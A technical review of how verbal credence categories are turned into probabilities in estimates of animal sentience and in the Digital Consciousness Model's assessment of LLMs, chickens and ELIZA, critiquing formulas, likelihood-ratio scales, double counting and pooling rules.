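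| Distribution for "very probably no" | Mean | Median | Chance of a value below 1% | Chance of a value below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Normal, clipped at 0 | 5.1% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Beta | 2.5% | 1.25% | 46% | 22% |

Clipping replaces every negative draw with exactly 0, which happens in 5% of draws here. Zero is a much stronger claim than "very probably no", because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of 0. The clipped curve also peaks at 5%, but an assessor who writes "very probably no" about bacteria may well mean something like one in a thousand or one in a million. The beta distribution is closer, though its mean of 2.5% would still be far too high for such an assessor.

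This band is among the narrowest in percentage points, but its odds run from 1 to 9 down through 1 to 999 and on towards zero, so the ratio between its two ends is unlimited. "Possibly no" covers 15 percentage points, but its odds less than double from one end to the other. If an assessor has a credence of one in a thousand and a codebook converts it to 5%, the expected number of conscious organisms is 50 times too high.

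This doesn't affect any of Duffy's 18 taxa, because Waldhorn used "very probably no" only for plants, protists and prokaryotes. Anyone who uses the conversion for simpler organisms should replace this band first.

### From marker grades to a score

The adjustment starts from the credence bands that Rethink Priorities used for single markers, such as "likely yes" for 75% to 100%. For each marker and taxon, Duffy's program picks a probability at random from the band, with every value equally likely, and records the marker as present with that probability. If it picks 0.82 from the "likely yes" band, for example, the marker has an 82% chance of being recorded as present. The program repeats this 10,000 times and adds up the markers present in each run. "Unknown" always counts as absent.

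Picking the probability at random from within each band makes the procedure look more sensitive to uncertainty than it is. Each run decides only once whether a marker is present, so the overall chance of "present" is the midpoint of the band, which is 87.5% for "likely yes", 62.5% for "lean yes", 37.5% for "lean no" and 12.5% for "likely no". Using those four numbers directly would give the same distribution of results. The program also treats the markers as independent, so the spread of the scores does not account for the possibility that an assessor graded every marker too generously, which would shift the average score.

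An untested marker adds nothing to the score, while a "likely no" adds 0.125 on average. A study that made a marker look improbable would therefore slightly raise the animal's estimated probability of sentience, by changing the entry from "unknown" to "likely no". Duffy let negative grades add to the score because the marker might still be present. This is reasonable by itself and becomes a problem only because unknowns count as zero.

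The program also gives "high-value" markers, which the team was confident bear on sentience, five times the weight of the others. This doesn't affect the main results. Duffy ran five models with different sets of markers and chose the one that uses only high-value markers. These all have the same weight, so it cancels out of the comparison that follows.

### Adjusting the prior

Duffy argues that finding classical conditioning in black soldier flies should hardly change the probability that they are sentient if conditioning also occurs unconsciously in humans. The program therefore calculates a second score for "sometimes operates unconsciously in humans", using the same markers and the same simulation. The animal's probability of sentience goes up if its score is higher than this second score and down if it is lower.

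Duffy's description and published figures fit this formula:

result = prior × (animal's score / score for unconscious human processes)^(1/4), with a maximum of 0.99

The figures for black soldier flies support this reconstruction most clearly. Their median falls from 0.325 to 0.218 and their 95th percentile from 0.853 to 0.574, both drops of about a third. If the formula multiplied the odds, as Bayes' rule does, a change that took the median to 0.218 would have lowered the 95th percentile only to about 0.77. Pigs, cows, chickens and octopuses all have a 95th percentile of exactly 0.99, which is the evidence for the maximum.

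Suppose there are 22 high-value markers, and ants are graded "likely yes" on six, "lean yes" on four, "likely no" on two and "unknown" on ten. Their average score is 6 × 0.875 + 4 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.125, or 8. If unconscious human processes average 12, the ratio is 8/12, or about 0.67. The fourth root of 0.67 is about 0.90, so the mean prior of 0.334 becomes 0.302. Duffy's published result is 0.300, but these grades were invented to come close to that figure, so the match is no evidence that they resemble the real ones.

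A single run can come out higher or lower, with a result of 0.281 if the simulated ant has only 6 markers and 0.319 if it has 10. The fourth root keeps these results close together even though the second score is two thirds higher than the first. The ten unknown markers matter about as much. If each had a 50% chance of being present, the average score would be 13, and the probability for ants would rise to 0.341 instead of falling.

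| Taxon | Mean prior | Mean result | 5th to 95th percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.850 | 0.925 | 0.737–0.990 |
| Chickens | 0.817 | 0.876 | 0.629–0.990 |
| Octopuses | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.439–0.990 |
| Bees | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.038–0.905 |
| Carp | 0.432 | 0.453 | 0.081–0.912 |
| Crayfish | 0.434 | 0.453 | 0.082–0.910 |
| Fruit flies | 0.425 | 0.451 | 0.067–0.919 |
| Crabs | 0.434 | 0.426 | 0.078–0.850 |
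| Ants | 0.334 | 0.300 | 0.032–0.580 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.457 | 0.294 | 0.079–0.574 |
| Spiders | 0.316 | 0.257 | 0.016–0.521 |
| Sea hares | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.002–0.384 |
| *C. elegans* | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0–0.268 |

Only five of the 18 means moved by more than 3.5 percentage points, so the results are mostly the 2019 opinions with small corrections. The choice of cut-offs can have a larger effect. Lowering Duffy's range for "probably yes" by 10 points would lower the priors for bees, fruit flies and crabs by 3.3 points each, whereas the markers changed the estimates for those animals by 1.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points.

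The one large change, to the estimate for black soldier flies, is probably due to missing research on them. They had no estimate from 2019, so Duffy gave them the prior for fruit flies. (The two published priors should match, but their 5th percentiles are 0.135 and 0.064, too big a gap to be chance variation among 10,000 draws.) Adjusting for the markers then raised the fruit fly estimate slightly and cut the black soldier fly estimate by about a third. The formula implies that fruit flies scored about six times as high on the markers. Fruit flies are a standard laboratory animal, and they are unlikely to really have six times as many of the important markers as another fly.

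Duffy therefore urges caution about the declines among invertebrates. Rethink Priorities also says in its summary of the project that it treats missing data as evidence against sentience, and presents this as a defence against the charge of favouring animals.

### The exponent and the resemblance to Bayes' theorem

Duffy calls the exponent of 1/4 "somewhat arbitrary" and says 1/2 or 1/6 would be equally justified. A smaller exponent keeps the result closer to the prior. The table applies each exponent to the published medians. The figures for 1/6 and 1/2 are approximate because they assume the ratio of scores is the same in every run.

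| Taxon | Median prior | Exponent 1/6 | Exponent 1/4 (published) | Exponent 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Octopuses | 0.729 | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.824 |
| Bees | 0.406 | 0.417 | 0.422 | 0.439 |
| Ants | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.212 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.325 | 0.249 | 0.218 | 0.146 |

The choice of exponent makes little difference for most of these animals, but it changes the estimate for black soldier flies from about 25% to 15%. With an exponent of 1/6, they would probably rank above ants instead of below them.

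The formula is modelled on Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence if the animal is conscious, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Duffy acknowledges that the analogy is "not watertight", since humans are the only organisms known for certain to be sentient and nobody knows how many markers a sentient organism should have. The formula also has a mathematical problem, because it divides by the score for unconscious human processes, which represents what a system would show without consciousness. This gives something like a likelihood ratio, which should multiply the odds rather than the probability.

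Multiplying a probability can give a result above 1, so the formula needs a maximum. At the 95th percentile, the prior for pigs is 0.983, and their markers multiply it by about 1.13, which gives 1.11. Multiplying the odds by 1.13 instead would never take the probability above 1, and it would raise the median for pigs from 0.864 to only 0.877, compared with the published median of 0.973.

The same strength of evidence also has different effects on different animals. Octopuses and fruit flies have almost the same ratio of scores, and the formula multiplies both medians by about 1.06. This is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.10 for fruit flies but 1.28 for octopuses, only because octopuses started from a higher prior. The formula therefore exaggerates favourable evidence for animals that the assessors already considered likely to be conscious.

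A more serious difficulty is that the formula compares only totals, so its result doesn't depend on which markers an animal has. Suppose there are ten markers, five of which can operate unconsciously in humans. One animal has only those five, and another has only the other five. Both animals score 5, the score for unconscious processes is also 5, and neither probability changes. But by Duffy's argument about conditioning, the evidence that the second animal is conscious is much stronger, since none of its markers is known to operate unconsciously. Comparing the animal with unconscious human processes marker by marker would fix this.

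A proper Bayesian calculation on counts of markers has the opposite fault. With the marker figures used earlier (80% of conscious systems and 40% of others have each marker), changing one marker from absent to present multiplies the odds by 6. Two such changes multiply them by 36, which is too high if the markers overlap, as many do. In Duffy's formula, going from 12 markers to 14 multiplies the probability by only 1.04. A small exponent is a crude way to allow for overlap, and nobody has measured how much overlap there is.

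### Counting the same evidence twice

A prior should not depend on the evidence the assessor is about to apply. But Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford based their 2019 estimates on their team's review of the markers, and Duffy used Hurford's figures from after that review instead of the earlier ones.

Rethink Priorities says it produced the new probabilities by "extending and updating" its table of invertebrate markers from the 2019 review. For the 13 taxa that had 2019 estimates, much of the same evidence therefore went into both the prior and the adjustment. The overlap is partial because the team added some findings and dropped the lower-value markers from the main model. The double counting is less direct for the five taxa without estimates of their own, because their priors came from other animals.

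Hurford's figures for fruit flies show how much double counting could distort an estimate. The review moved Hurford's estimate from 10% to 30%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Applying the same evidence a second time would raise it from 30% to 62%. Duffy's formula raised the mean for fruit flies by less than 3 points, because the fourth root weakens every adjustment. The small exponent therefore limits the error from double counting, but only by preventing the markers from contributing much.

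Duffy could have avoided the problem in two other ways. The first was to start from Hurford's pre-review figures and apply the markers at full strength, though Hurford had to reconstruct those figures from memory and the other two assessors had no such figures. The second was to keep the 2019 estimates and adjust them only for studies published since.

### What coarse bands lose

Putting a credence into a band also discards information. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If events to which an assessor gives probability p happen with frequency p, replacing p with the band's midpoint, m, raises the expected score by (p − m)².

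When credences are spread evenly over a band, this loss averages one twelfth of the squared width. For a band 25 points wide, it is 0.0052. A perfectly calibrated assessor with a credence of 22.5% would expect a score of about 0.174, so the band makes the score only about 3% worse. The narrower bands lose less. By this measure, six categories are nearly as good as exact numbers, as long as each range matches what the assessor meant.

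However, the Brier score is not very sensitive to errors in probabilities near zero. Replacing a credence of 0.1% with 5% raises the expected score by only 0.0024, but it multiplies the expected number of conscious animals by 50. The logarithmic score penalises an assessor by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the same replacement makes this expected penalty almost seven times as large. Coarse bands are therefore good enough for deciding whether octopuses are more likely than not to be conscious, but not for multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of nematodes.

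Bands also hide differences within a category and exaggerate differences across a boundary. Waldhorn considered the evidence for cockroaches weaker than that for ants or spiders, but all three are in "possibly yes" and get the same range of 50% to 65%. Replacing credences of 49% and 51% with the midpoints of their bands would put them 15 points apart.

### Asking the assessor or comparing with other species

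The simplest way to find out what Waldhorn meant would have been to ask for a lowest and a highest probability for each category, or preferably for each taxon. Waldhorn had said that no number would be informative, but a very wide range would still have been a valid answer. If Waldhorn had replied "anywhere from 0.1% to 40%" for *C. elegans*, the conversion could have recorded that range without losing information.

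West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, recommends a more formal version of this: formal expert elicitation, an established method of collecting experts' opinions that makes their value judgements visible. West objects that the philosopher Jonathan Birch's proposals for policy on possibly sentient beings require scientists who are not accountable to the public to make consequential moral judgements. A similar worry applies to the conversion table. The decision to start "probably no" at 10%, which appeared in a footnote, raised the estimate for nematodes several-fold. In an elicitation, the experts would at least have chosen that number themselves and given their reasons.

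Another approach anchors the categories to reference species. An assessor first assigns a probability of consciousness to a few familiar animals, such as 85% for chickens and 2% for *C. elegans*, and then places other taxa between them. This shows whether two assessors who both write "possibly yes" mean the same thing, but not whether the anchors are right, because nobody knows whether the reference species are conscious either.

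Duffy's borrowed priors show how a poorly chosen prior can distort the results. Carp and salmon had no 2019 estimates, so Duffy gave them the prior for crabs, and they ended up at about 45%, the same as crayfish. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for a credence below 30% that carp or salmon are sentient, but their medians are only about 33% and their 5th percentiles are about 8%. Many people who doubt that crabs are conscious don't doubt that fish are, so the prior for chickens, or one between those for chickens and crabs, would have been at least as defensible.

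Rethink Priorities described all the project's estimates as "placeholders" until better research is available. A later version of the project's code, last updated in July 2023, assumes a distribution for each species' probability of sentience instead of deriving it from lists of markers. This removes the double counting and the arbitrary exponent, but the figures now depend entirely on the judgement of whoever chooses the distributions.

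## Turning words for strength of evidence into likelihood ratios: the Digital Consciousness Model

The animal estimates converted each verbal category directly into a probability, which mixed the assessor's prior with the evidence. An assessor can instead describe the strength of each finding in words, such as "strong support", and assign each phrase a likelihood ratio. This keeps the prior separate, so people who disagree about it can still use the same evidence. The Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller and colleagues published in January 2026, uses this method for 206 traits of AI systems and animals.

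In the model, these traits are called indicators. They include being made of carbon compounds, doing well on a set of visual puzzles, and behaving as if mourning a loss. Indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as selective attention, self-modelling and biological similarity, usually through about 70 intermediate subfeatures. The features in turn are evidence for consciousness.

The model has 13 stances, which are theories or informal views about which traits matter and how much. How strongly a feature counts depends on the stance. Some stances are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which links consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to many specialised processes. Others are rules of thumb, such as the "person-like" stance, on which a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. The program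 calculates a separate posterior for each stance and then combines them.

Experts gave their credence that a system has each indicator. Sixteen experts assessed the large language models (LLMs) of 2024, though only six answered every question. Two experts assessed chickens. The team supplied its own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked keywords out of a user's message and replied from fixed scripts. For each indicator, the team averaged the experts' credences. The program then does hundreds of runs, each producing its own posterior. If the average credence for an indicator is 0.6, the program records the indicator as present in about 60% of the runs and absent in the rest.

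When experts withhold judgement on an indicator, the program skips it, so missing evidence leaves the odds unchanged. In the animal estimates, missing evidence counted as absence. Skipping also suits questions that hardly apply to a system, such as whether a chicken can control its logits (the scores from which a language model picks its next word).

The experts' answers depend partly on interpretation. One question asks whether the system systematically prefers some activities to others, so an expert has to decide what counts as a preference in a machine. An expert who doubts that machines could be conscious may also be less willing to say that they prefer anything, and that doubt then enters the model as if it were evidence. For indicators that come in degrees, Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that an answer of 0.6 may partly reflect how much of the trait the expert thinks the system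 has.

### Support and demandingness

For each stance, the team rated every relevant feature for support and demandingness. Support is the likelihood ratio for finding the feature, or how many times as common it is among conscious systems as among others. Demandingness is how rare the feature is among systems that aren't conscious, expressed as the odds that such a system lacks it. The team also rated the links from indicators to subfeatures and from subfeatures to features in these two ways, but those ratings don't vary between stances.

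Both scales have nine steps, with four on each side of neutral. The negative steps on the support scale are for features that count against consciousness, although none of the 13 stances lists one.

| Word | Starting value | Share of non-conscious systems with the feature, if it is this demanding | The same share, if it is this undemanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Weak | 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
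| Moderate | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| Strong | 8 | 11% | 89% |
| Overwhelming | 50 | 2% | 98% |

The paper does not derive the values 1.5, 3, 8 and 50, so they are as much a matter of judgement as the cut-offs in the animal estimates.

Support can't always be used directly as a likelihood ratio. If half of all non-conscious systems have a feature, it can't be 50 times as common among conscious ones, because it would be only twice as common even if all of them had it. The program therefore multiplies the odds of having the feature instead of the probability. It first multiplies support by 8 for overwhelmingly demanding features, 3 for strongly demanding ones and 1.5 for moderately demanding ones.

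For example, a feature may have overwhelming support and also be overwhelmingly demanding. The odds of a non-conscious system having it are 1 to 50, so 1 in 51 has it. Support is 50 × 8, or 400, and multiplying the odds by this gives 8 to 1 for conscious systems, so 8 in 9 have it. Finding the feature has a likelihood ratio of 8/9 divided by 1/51, or about 45. Finding it absent has a ratio of 1/9 divided by 50/51, or about 0.1.

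If demandingness is neutral instead, the odds are 1 to 1 among non-conscious systems and 50 to 1 among conscious ones. Presence then has a ratio of 50/51 divided by 1/2, or about 2, and absence has a ratio of 1/51 divided by 1/2, or about 0.04. The same phrase, "overwhelming support", can therefore describe a feature whose presence is very strong evidence or one that matters mainly when it is missing. Shiller and colleagues list these ratios, among others:

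| Support | Demandingness | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Overwhelmingly demanding | 45 | 0.1 |
| Overwhelming | Strongly demanding | 8.5 | 0.06 |
| Overwhelming | Neutral | 2 | 0.04 |
| Strong | Strongly demanding | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Strong | Strongly undemanding | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Moderate | Moderately demanding | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| Weak | Overwhelmingly demanding | 9.8 | 0.8 |
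| Weak | Weakly demanding | 1.2 | 0.88 |

The last two rows show how far the words can be from their ordinary meaning. A feature with "weak support" can have a ratio of 9.8, higher than that of a feature with overwhelming support that is only strongly demanding. Without the extra factor of 8, the ratio would be about 1.5. The team added the factors because it thought rare, diagnostic features should count for more. But a rare feature is evidence of consciousness only if it is more common among conscious systems than among others, and the support rating was already supposed to measure that.

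The reversal affects at least one stance, "simple valence", which is based on signs that a system evaluates things as good or bad. This stance gives weak support to being an organism and moderate support to having a body. But the published procedure gives being an organism a ratio of about 3.2, because it is strongly demanding, and having a body a ratio of only 1.2, because it is moderately undemanding.

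Another setting, the rating of a feature as undemanding, seems to have the opposite effect from the one the team intended. Shiller and colleagues explain in a footnote that they usually give this rating when a feature's absence shouldn't matter much, as when biological similarity is used as evidence of computational similarity. But when nearly all systems have a feature, its absence can be more informative than its presence, as with conditioned learning in animals. The "computational analogy" stance, on which a system need not be biological to be conscious, gives biological similarity moderate support and rates it strongly undemanding. The likelihood ratio is then 1.08 if biological similarity is present and 0.36 if it is absent. A computer's lack of biological similarity would by itself lower a prior of 1/6 to about 7%. This may be part of the reason the stance is one of the two on which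 the evidence counts most strongly against LLMs.

### One indicator through the chain

A system meets the indicator "self-representations" if it represents itself in a way that is structurally or functionally distinct from how it represents others. This indicator is evidence for the feature of self-modelling. Self-modelling is central to the higher-order stance, on which a system is conscious if it can represent its own mental states, so the team rated it as overwhelming support for that stance and as overwhelmingly demanding. On that stance, as calculated above, 8 in 9 conscious systems model themselves, as do 1 in 51 systems that are not conscious.

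The paper doesn't list the ratings that link indicators to features. If this indicator is linked directly to self-modeling, with strong support and strong demandingness, it would appear in 75% of systems that model themselves and 11% of systems that don't.

A conscious system has a 68% chance of showing the indicator, which is the sum of the chance that it models itself and shows the indicator (8/9 × 75%) and the chance that it shows the indicator without modelling itself (1/9 × 11%). For a system that isn't conscious, the sum is 1/51 × 75% plus 50/51 × 11%, or about 12%. The indicator's likelihood ratio is therefore about 5.5. This is lower than the ratio for either link (45 and 6.7), because the indicator is an imperfect sign of the feature and the feature is an imperfect sign of consciousness.

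If the credence starts at 1/6, finding the indicator raises it to 52%, and finding it absent lowers it to 7%. If the experts' average credence that the indicator is present is 0.6, the program treats it as present in about 60% of runs and absent in about 40%, so the resulting credence averages 34%.

The same indicator has a different effect on other stances. Attention schema theory holds that a system is conscious if it has an internal model of its own attention. The team gave self-modelling strong support on this stance and rated it strongly demanding, so the indicator raises the credence to only 39%. Global workspace theory doesn't list self-modelling, so the indicator has no effect there through this feature.

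### Counting correlated markers twice

The model assumes that the indicators of a feature are independent of one another, given whether the feature is present. It also assumes that features are independent of one another, given whether the system is conscious. Shiller and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic but adopted them to keep the model manageable.

Treating overlapping markers as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, that 80% of conscious systems and 20% of others have each of two markers, so that finding one raises a prior of 1/6 to 44%. If the markers are independent within both groups, the likelihood ratio for finding both is 4 × 4 = 16, and the credence rises to 76%. But if the second marker only redescribes the first, it adds no information, and the credence should stay at 44%.

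Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that, among systems with the first marker, 90% of the conscious ones and 60% of the others also have the second. The second marker then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the credence should be 55%. The error also occurs with negative findings. Two independent absences would lower the prior to 1.2%, while one absence counted under two names should lower it only to 4.8%.

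The model's list contains some near-duplicates. "Self-representation" and "self-representations" are separate indicators, but the questions put to the experts are almost the same. "Self-capability assessment" and "self-competence assessment" are also similar.

Shiller and colleagues expect the model's layers to limit the error from overlapping indicators, because such indicators usually feed into the same subfeature. However many indicators point to self-modelling, their combined ratio can't exceed 45, the ratio for self-modelling itself. With the strengths assumed earlier, one indicator has a ratio of 5.5, two have a combined ratio of 22, and four have 44. Without the shared feature, four such indicators would have a ratio of about 900. The layers therefore prevent a long list of similar indicators from outweighing all the other evidence, but they do little to correct for a single duplicate.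 If two indicators are really the same, the credence should stay at 52%, but the model would raise it to 81%.

No such limit applies to the features themselves. The "embodied agency" stance has three: having a body, being an organism and pursuing goals. Each has strong support and is strongly demanding, so their combined likelihood ratio is about 300, enough to raise a credence of 1/6 to 98%. But practically every organism has a body, so once an assessor knows that a system is an organism, learning that it has a body adds almost no evidence. Without that feature, the ratio is about 45 and the credence is 90%.

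The independence assumption also prevents the model from representing a theory that requires two features together. Suppose each feature has strong support and is strongly demanding, and a system has one but lacks the other. The theory implies that the system is not conscious, but in the model the likelihood ratios of 6.7 and 0.3 combine to roughly 1.9, which raises the credence that it is conscious from 17% to about 28%.

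The random draws cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose experts give each of two closely related indicators a 50% probability. The system probably has both or neither, but the program draws them separately, so in half of its runs the system has exactly one. This makes the results less extreme than they should be.

### Results for four systems

All the main results start from a prior of 1/6. The team combined the stances first with equal weights and then with weights based on how plausible 13 experts in consciousness research found each stance. The two methods gave almost the same medians.

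| System | Lowest and highest medians among stances | Median, equal weights | Median, expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.20 to 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 2024 LLMs | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA | at most 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

On every stance, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness for humans and chickens and lowered it for ELIZA. For LLMs, the probability rose on four stances: cognitive complexity (0.57), person-like, simple valence, and a version of recurrent processing theory on which any suitable feedback loop counts. It fell on the other nine and was lowest on biological analogy and on field mechanisms, which ties consciousness to electromagnetic fields in the brain.

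The likelihood ratios for LLMs range from about 0.1 on the least favourable stances to 6.6 on the most favourable. LLMs did better than chickens only on the cognitive complexity and person-like stances. Chickens did best on embodied agency, biological analogy and simple valence, and worst on the higher-order and attention schema stances. Those two emphasise metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states, and researchers disagree about whether non-human animals have it.

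Some of these figures follow almost directly from the choice of words. On the biological analogy stance, biological similarity has overwhelming support and is overwhelmingly demanding, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. This lowers a prior of 1/6 to 2.2%. The published median for LLMs is 2%, so the stance's other features evidently have little net effect. Someone convinced that only living things can be conscious would put the probability at 0%, but the scale doesn't allow this, because even its strongest terms imply that 1 in 9 conscious systems lacks the feature.

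Shiller and colleagues describe the overall result as a weighted average of the stances, but 0.08 appears to be the median of all the runs pooled together. The median for LLMs was 0.57 on one stance, above 1/6 on three more, and at least 0.02 on the other nine. The average of the 13 medians must be at least (0.57 + 3 × 0.167 + 9 × 0.02) / 13, or about 0.096, and is probably higher because this calculation uses the lowest possible figure for most stances. Anyone who wants an expected number of conscious systems needs the average rather than the median, assuming it makes sense to average over theories.

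The team also calculated an overall likelihood ratio for each system by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. For humans the posterior odds are 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, and the prior odds are 1/5, so the ratio is 28.3.

| System | Published ratio | Ratio recomputed from the medians |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.33 | 28.3 |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 4.4 to 4.8 |
| 2024 LLMs | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.05 | 0.03 |

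The figure for ELIZA doesn't match. A median of 0.006 gives 0.006/0.994 × 5, or 0.03. Rounding the median to 0.01 first gives the published 0.05. With the correction, the evidence against ELIZA is about 33 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, though this makes no practical difference to anyone's view of ELIZA.

The blog post *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* converts the ratios back into words. It describes 28.33 and 0.05 as "very strong evidence", 4.6 as "strong evidence" and 0.43 as "evidence". The paper also calls the evidence about chickens strong. On the model's own scale, however, strong support starts at 8 and moderate support at 3, so 4.6 lies between the two. The ratio of 0.43 for LLMs amounts to 2.3 to 1 against consciousness (1/0.43), which lies between weak and moderate.

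### Other priors

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that LLMs have an 8% chance of being conscious. Readers can use the ratios to start from a different prior. The figures below are approximate, and those for ELIZA use the corrected ratio of 0.03.

| Prior | Humans | Chickens | 2024 LLMs | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 76% | 34% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1/6 | 85% | 48% | 8% | 0.6% |
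| 50% | 97% | 82% | 30% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 98% | 79% | 21% |

With a prior of 50%, the team's own run for humans gave a posterior of 95%, slightly below the 97% in the table, so the overall ratios are approximate.

The team reran the model with several priors and found that two results were robust. The evidence almost always moved the probability in the same direction, and the four systems stayed in the same order. On a single stance, Bayes' rule guarantees both results when all systems share a prior, so the test mainly shows that the program works as it should. For any shared prior other than 0 or 1, a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a system with a higher ratio ends up with a higher probability.

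The one exception was the less restrictive version of recurrent processing theory, on which the evidence favoured consciousness in LLMs under one prior and counted against it under another. Both priors averaged 50% and differed only in how concentrated they were around that average. Shiller and colleagues suspect that the more spread-out prior was more sensitive to uncertainty within the stance. But the model was run on one system at a time, and in that case only the prior's average should affect the result. Random variation between runs is the likelier explanation, since the evidence on this stance is close to neutral for LLMs.

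The order can change if different systems get different priors. With a prior of 10% for chickens and 90% for LLMs, the posteriors would be 34% and 79%. Few people would choose those priors, and the team's own example uses 90% for humans and chickens and 10% for LLMs and ELIZA. The posteriors are then about 98% for chickens and about 5% for LLMs, but most of that gap was already in the priors.

### Fewer categories

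A more informative test, in an appendix, changed the scale itself by merging its nine steps into five for 11 of the stances. "Overwhelming" became "strong" and "moderate" became "weak", for both support and demandingness, and the rest of the model stayed the same.

The order of the systems and the direction of the changes stayed similar, but the results for humans and ELIZA became much less extreme. On global workspace theory, the probability for humans fell from about 0.80 to 0.40, and for chickens from about 0.57 to 0.30. The likelihood ratio for human consciousness on that theory fell from 20 to a little over 3.

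Three of the main features on that stance (selective attention, modularity and coherence) have strong support and are moderately demanding, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 when present. In the coarser version they become weakly demanding and lose the extra factor of 1.5, so each ratio drops to 2.1. The combined ratio for all three falls from about 33 to about 9. The links lower in the chain weaken too.

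Shiller and colleagues conclude that the results are largely robust and that the coarser scale loses important detail. But they tested only mergers that replaced the larger number with the smaller one, so less extreme results were to be expected. Turning "weak" into "moderate" and "strong" into "overwhelming" would presumably have made the results more extreme. They also haven't tested other numbers for the same words, such as 5 instead of 8 for "strong", which they list as future work. Until someone does, the direction of the evidence is better supported than its size. The ratio of 0.43 for LLMs is close enough to 1 that moderate changes to the scale could matter.

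### Later systems and the 2026 update

These results are for LLMs of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They don't cover later reasoning models or systems that act as agents, and Shiller and colleagues did not consider the models they assessed the best candidates for consciousness among AI systems. Several indicators concern abilities that developers have been trying to improve, including planning, long tasks, tool use and learning new games. Better performance on these would raise the result on stances such as cognitive complexity. It would have little effect on the result for biological analogy, where LLMs score low mainly because they aren't alive. For newer systems, the results could therefore differ more between stances even as the overall figure rises.

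An August 2026 article in The Economist used the same model and indicators. According to a note Shiller and colleagues added to their paper, the article drew on updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version of the model. The note doesn't include the new probabilities or the details of the calibration, so it doesn't show whether the figure for LLMs rose or fell. Any difference from the January results could come from the data, the calibration or both, and a comparison would need to separate these effects before treating the difference as a trend in AI.

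Arvo Muñoz Morán, a member of the team, has also worked on a second Bayesian model, presented in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description at which, according to each theory, consciousness depends on a system's organisation: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. The model combines credences in the theories with evidence from indicators at each level. Much of the disagreement about LLMs in the Digital Consciousness Model would fit this scheme, because LLMs do well on stances that focus on what a system can do and poorly on those that require a living body.

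## Combining assessors and theories

Duffy's prior that the worm *C. elegans* is conscious has a mean of 7.8% and a median of 0.5%. Both figures summarise the same 10,000 simulated credences, drawn equally from the judgements of Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Hurford. The three assessors disagreed so much about worms that the result depends heavily on how their credences are pooled, or combined into one. The 13 stances in the Digital Consciousness Model also disagree, so they too require a choice of pooling method.

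### Four pooling rules

Let p₁ to pₙ be the assessors' probabilities and o₁ to oₙ their odds, where each o is p/(1 − p). The last column of the table shows what each rule gives for three assessors who answer 1%, 10% and 60%.

| Rule | Formula with equal weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | p = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 23.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o/(1 + o) | 10.6% |
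| Median | the middle value | 10% |
| Mixture | f(x) = (f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x))/n, where each f is one assessor's distribution over probabilities | a distribution with a mean of 23.7% |

The arithmetic mean keeps the probabilities of related claims consistent. Suppose one assessor gives an animal an 80% chance of being conscious, made up of 60% for having good or bad feelings and 20% for having only neutral experiences. A second assessor gives 20%, made up of 10% and 10%. The arithmetic means are 50%, 35% and 15%, and the two parts still add up to the total. The geometric mean of odds, applied to each claim separately, gives 50%, 29% and 14%, so the two parts add up to only 43%.

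Taking the geometric mean of odds amounts to averaging their logarithms, so a move from 1% to 0.1% counts about as much as a move from 50% to 9%. The result is therefore sensitive to differences near zero that barely affect the arithmetic mean. If one assessor answers exactly 0, the pooled figure is 0, whatever the others answer.

The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. That is useful if one of them comes from an assessor who misread the question, but it also discards information. If two assessors say 1% and the third says 90%, the median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the third had said 2%.

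A mixture of the assessors' distributions keeps their disagreement visible. To draw from it, a program picks an assessor at random and then a probability from that assessor's distribution. The mixture's mean always equals the arithmetic mean of the assessors' means, but its median depends on the shapes of their distributions.

### The three-assessor mixture

Duffy used a mixture. For Davis, Duffy fitted the low, high and best estimates with either a normal curve or a lognormal one, which has a long tail of high values. For Waldhorn, Duffy used the ranges assigned to the six verbal categories, and for Hurford, a range extending 10% of the value on either side of the single figure from after the 2019 review.

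Rethink Priorities published the input figures. Davis's range is approximately 0% to less than 1% for *C. elegans*, and about 0.001% to 5% for sea hares, with a best guess below 1%.

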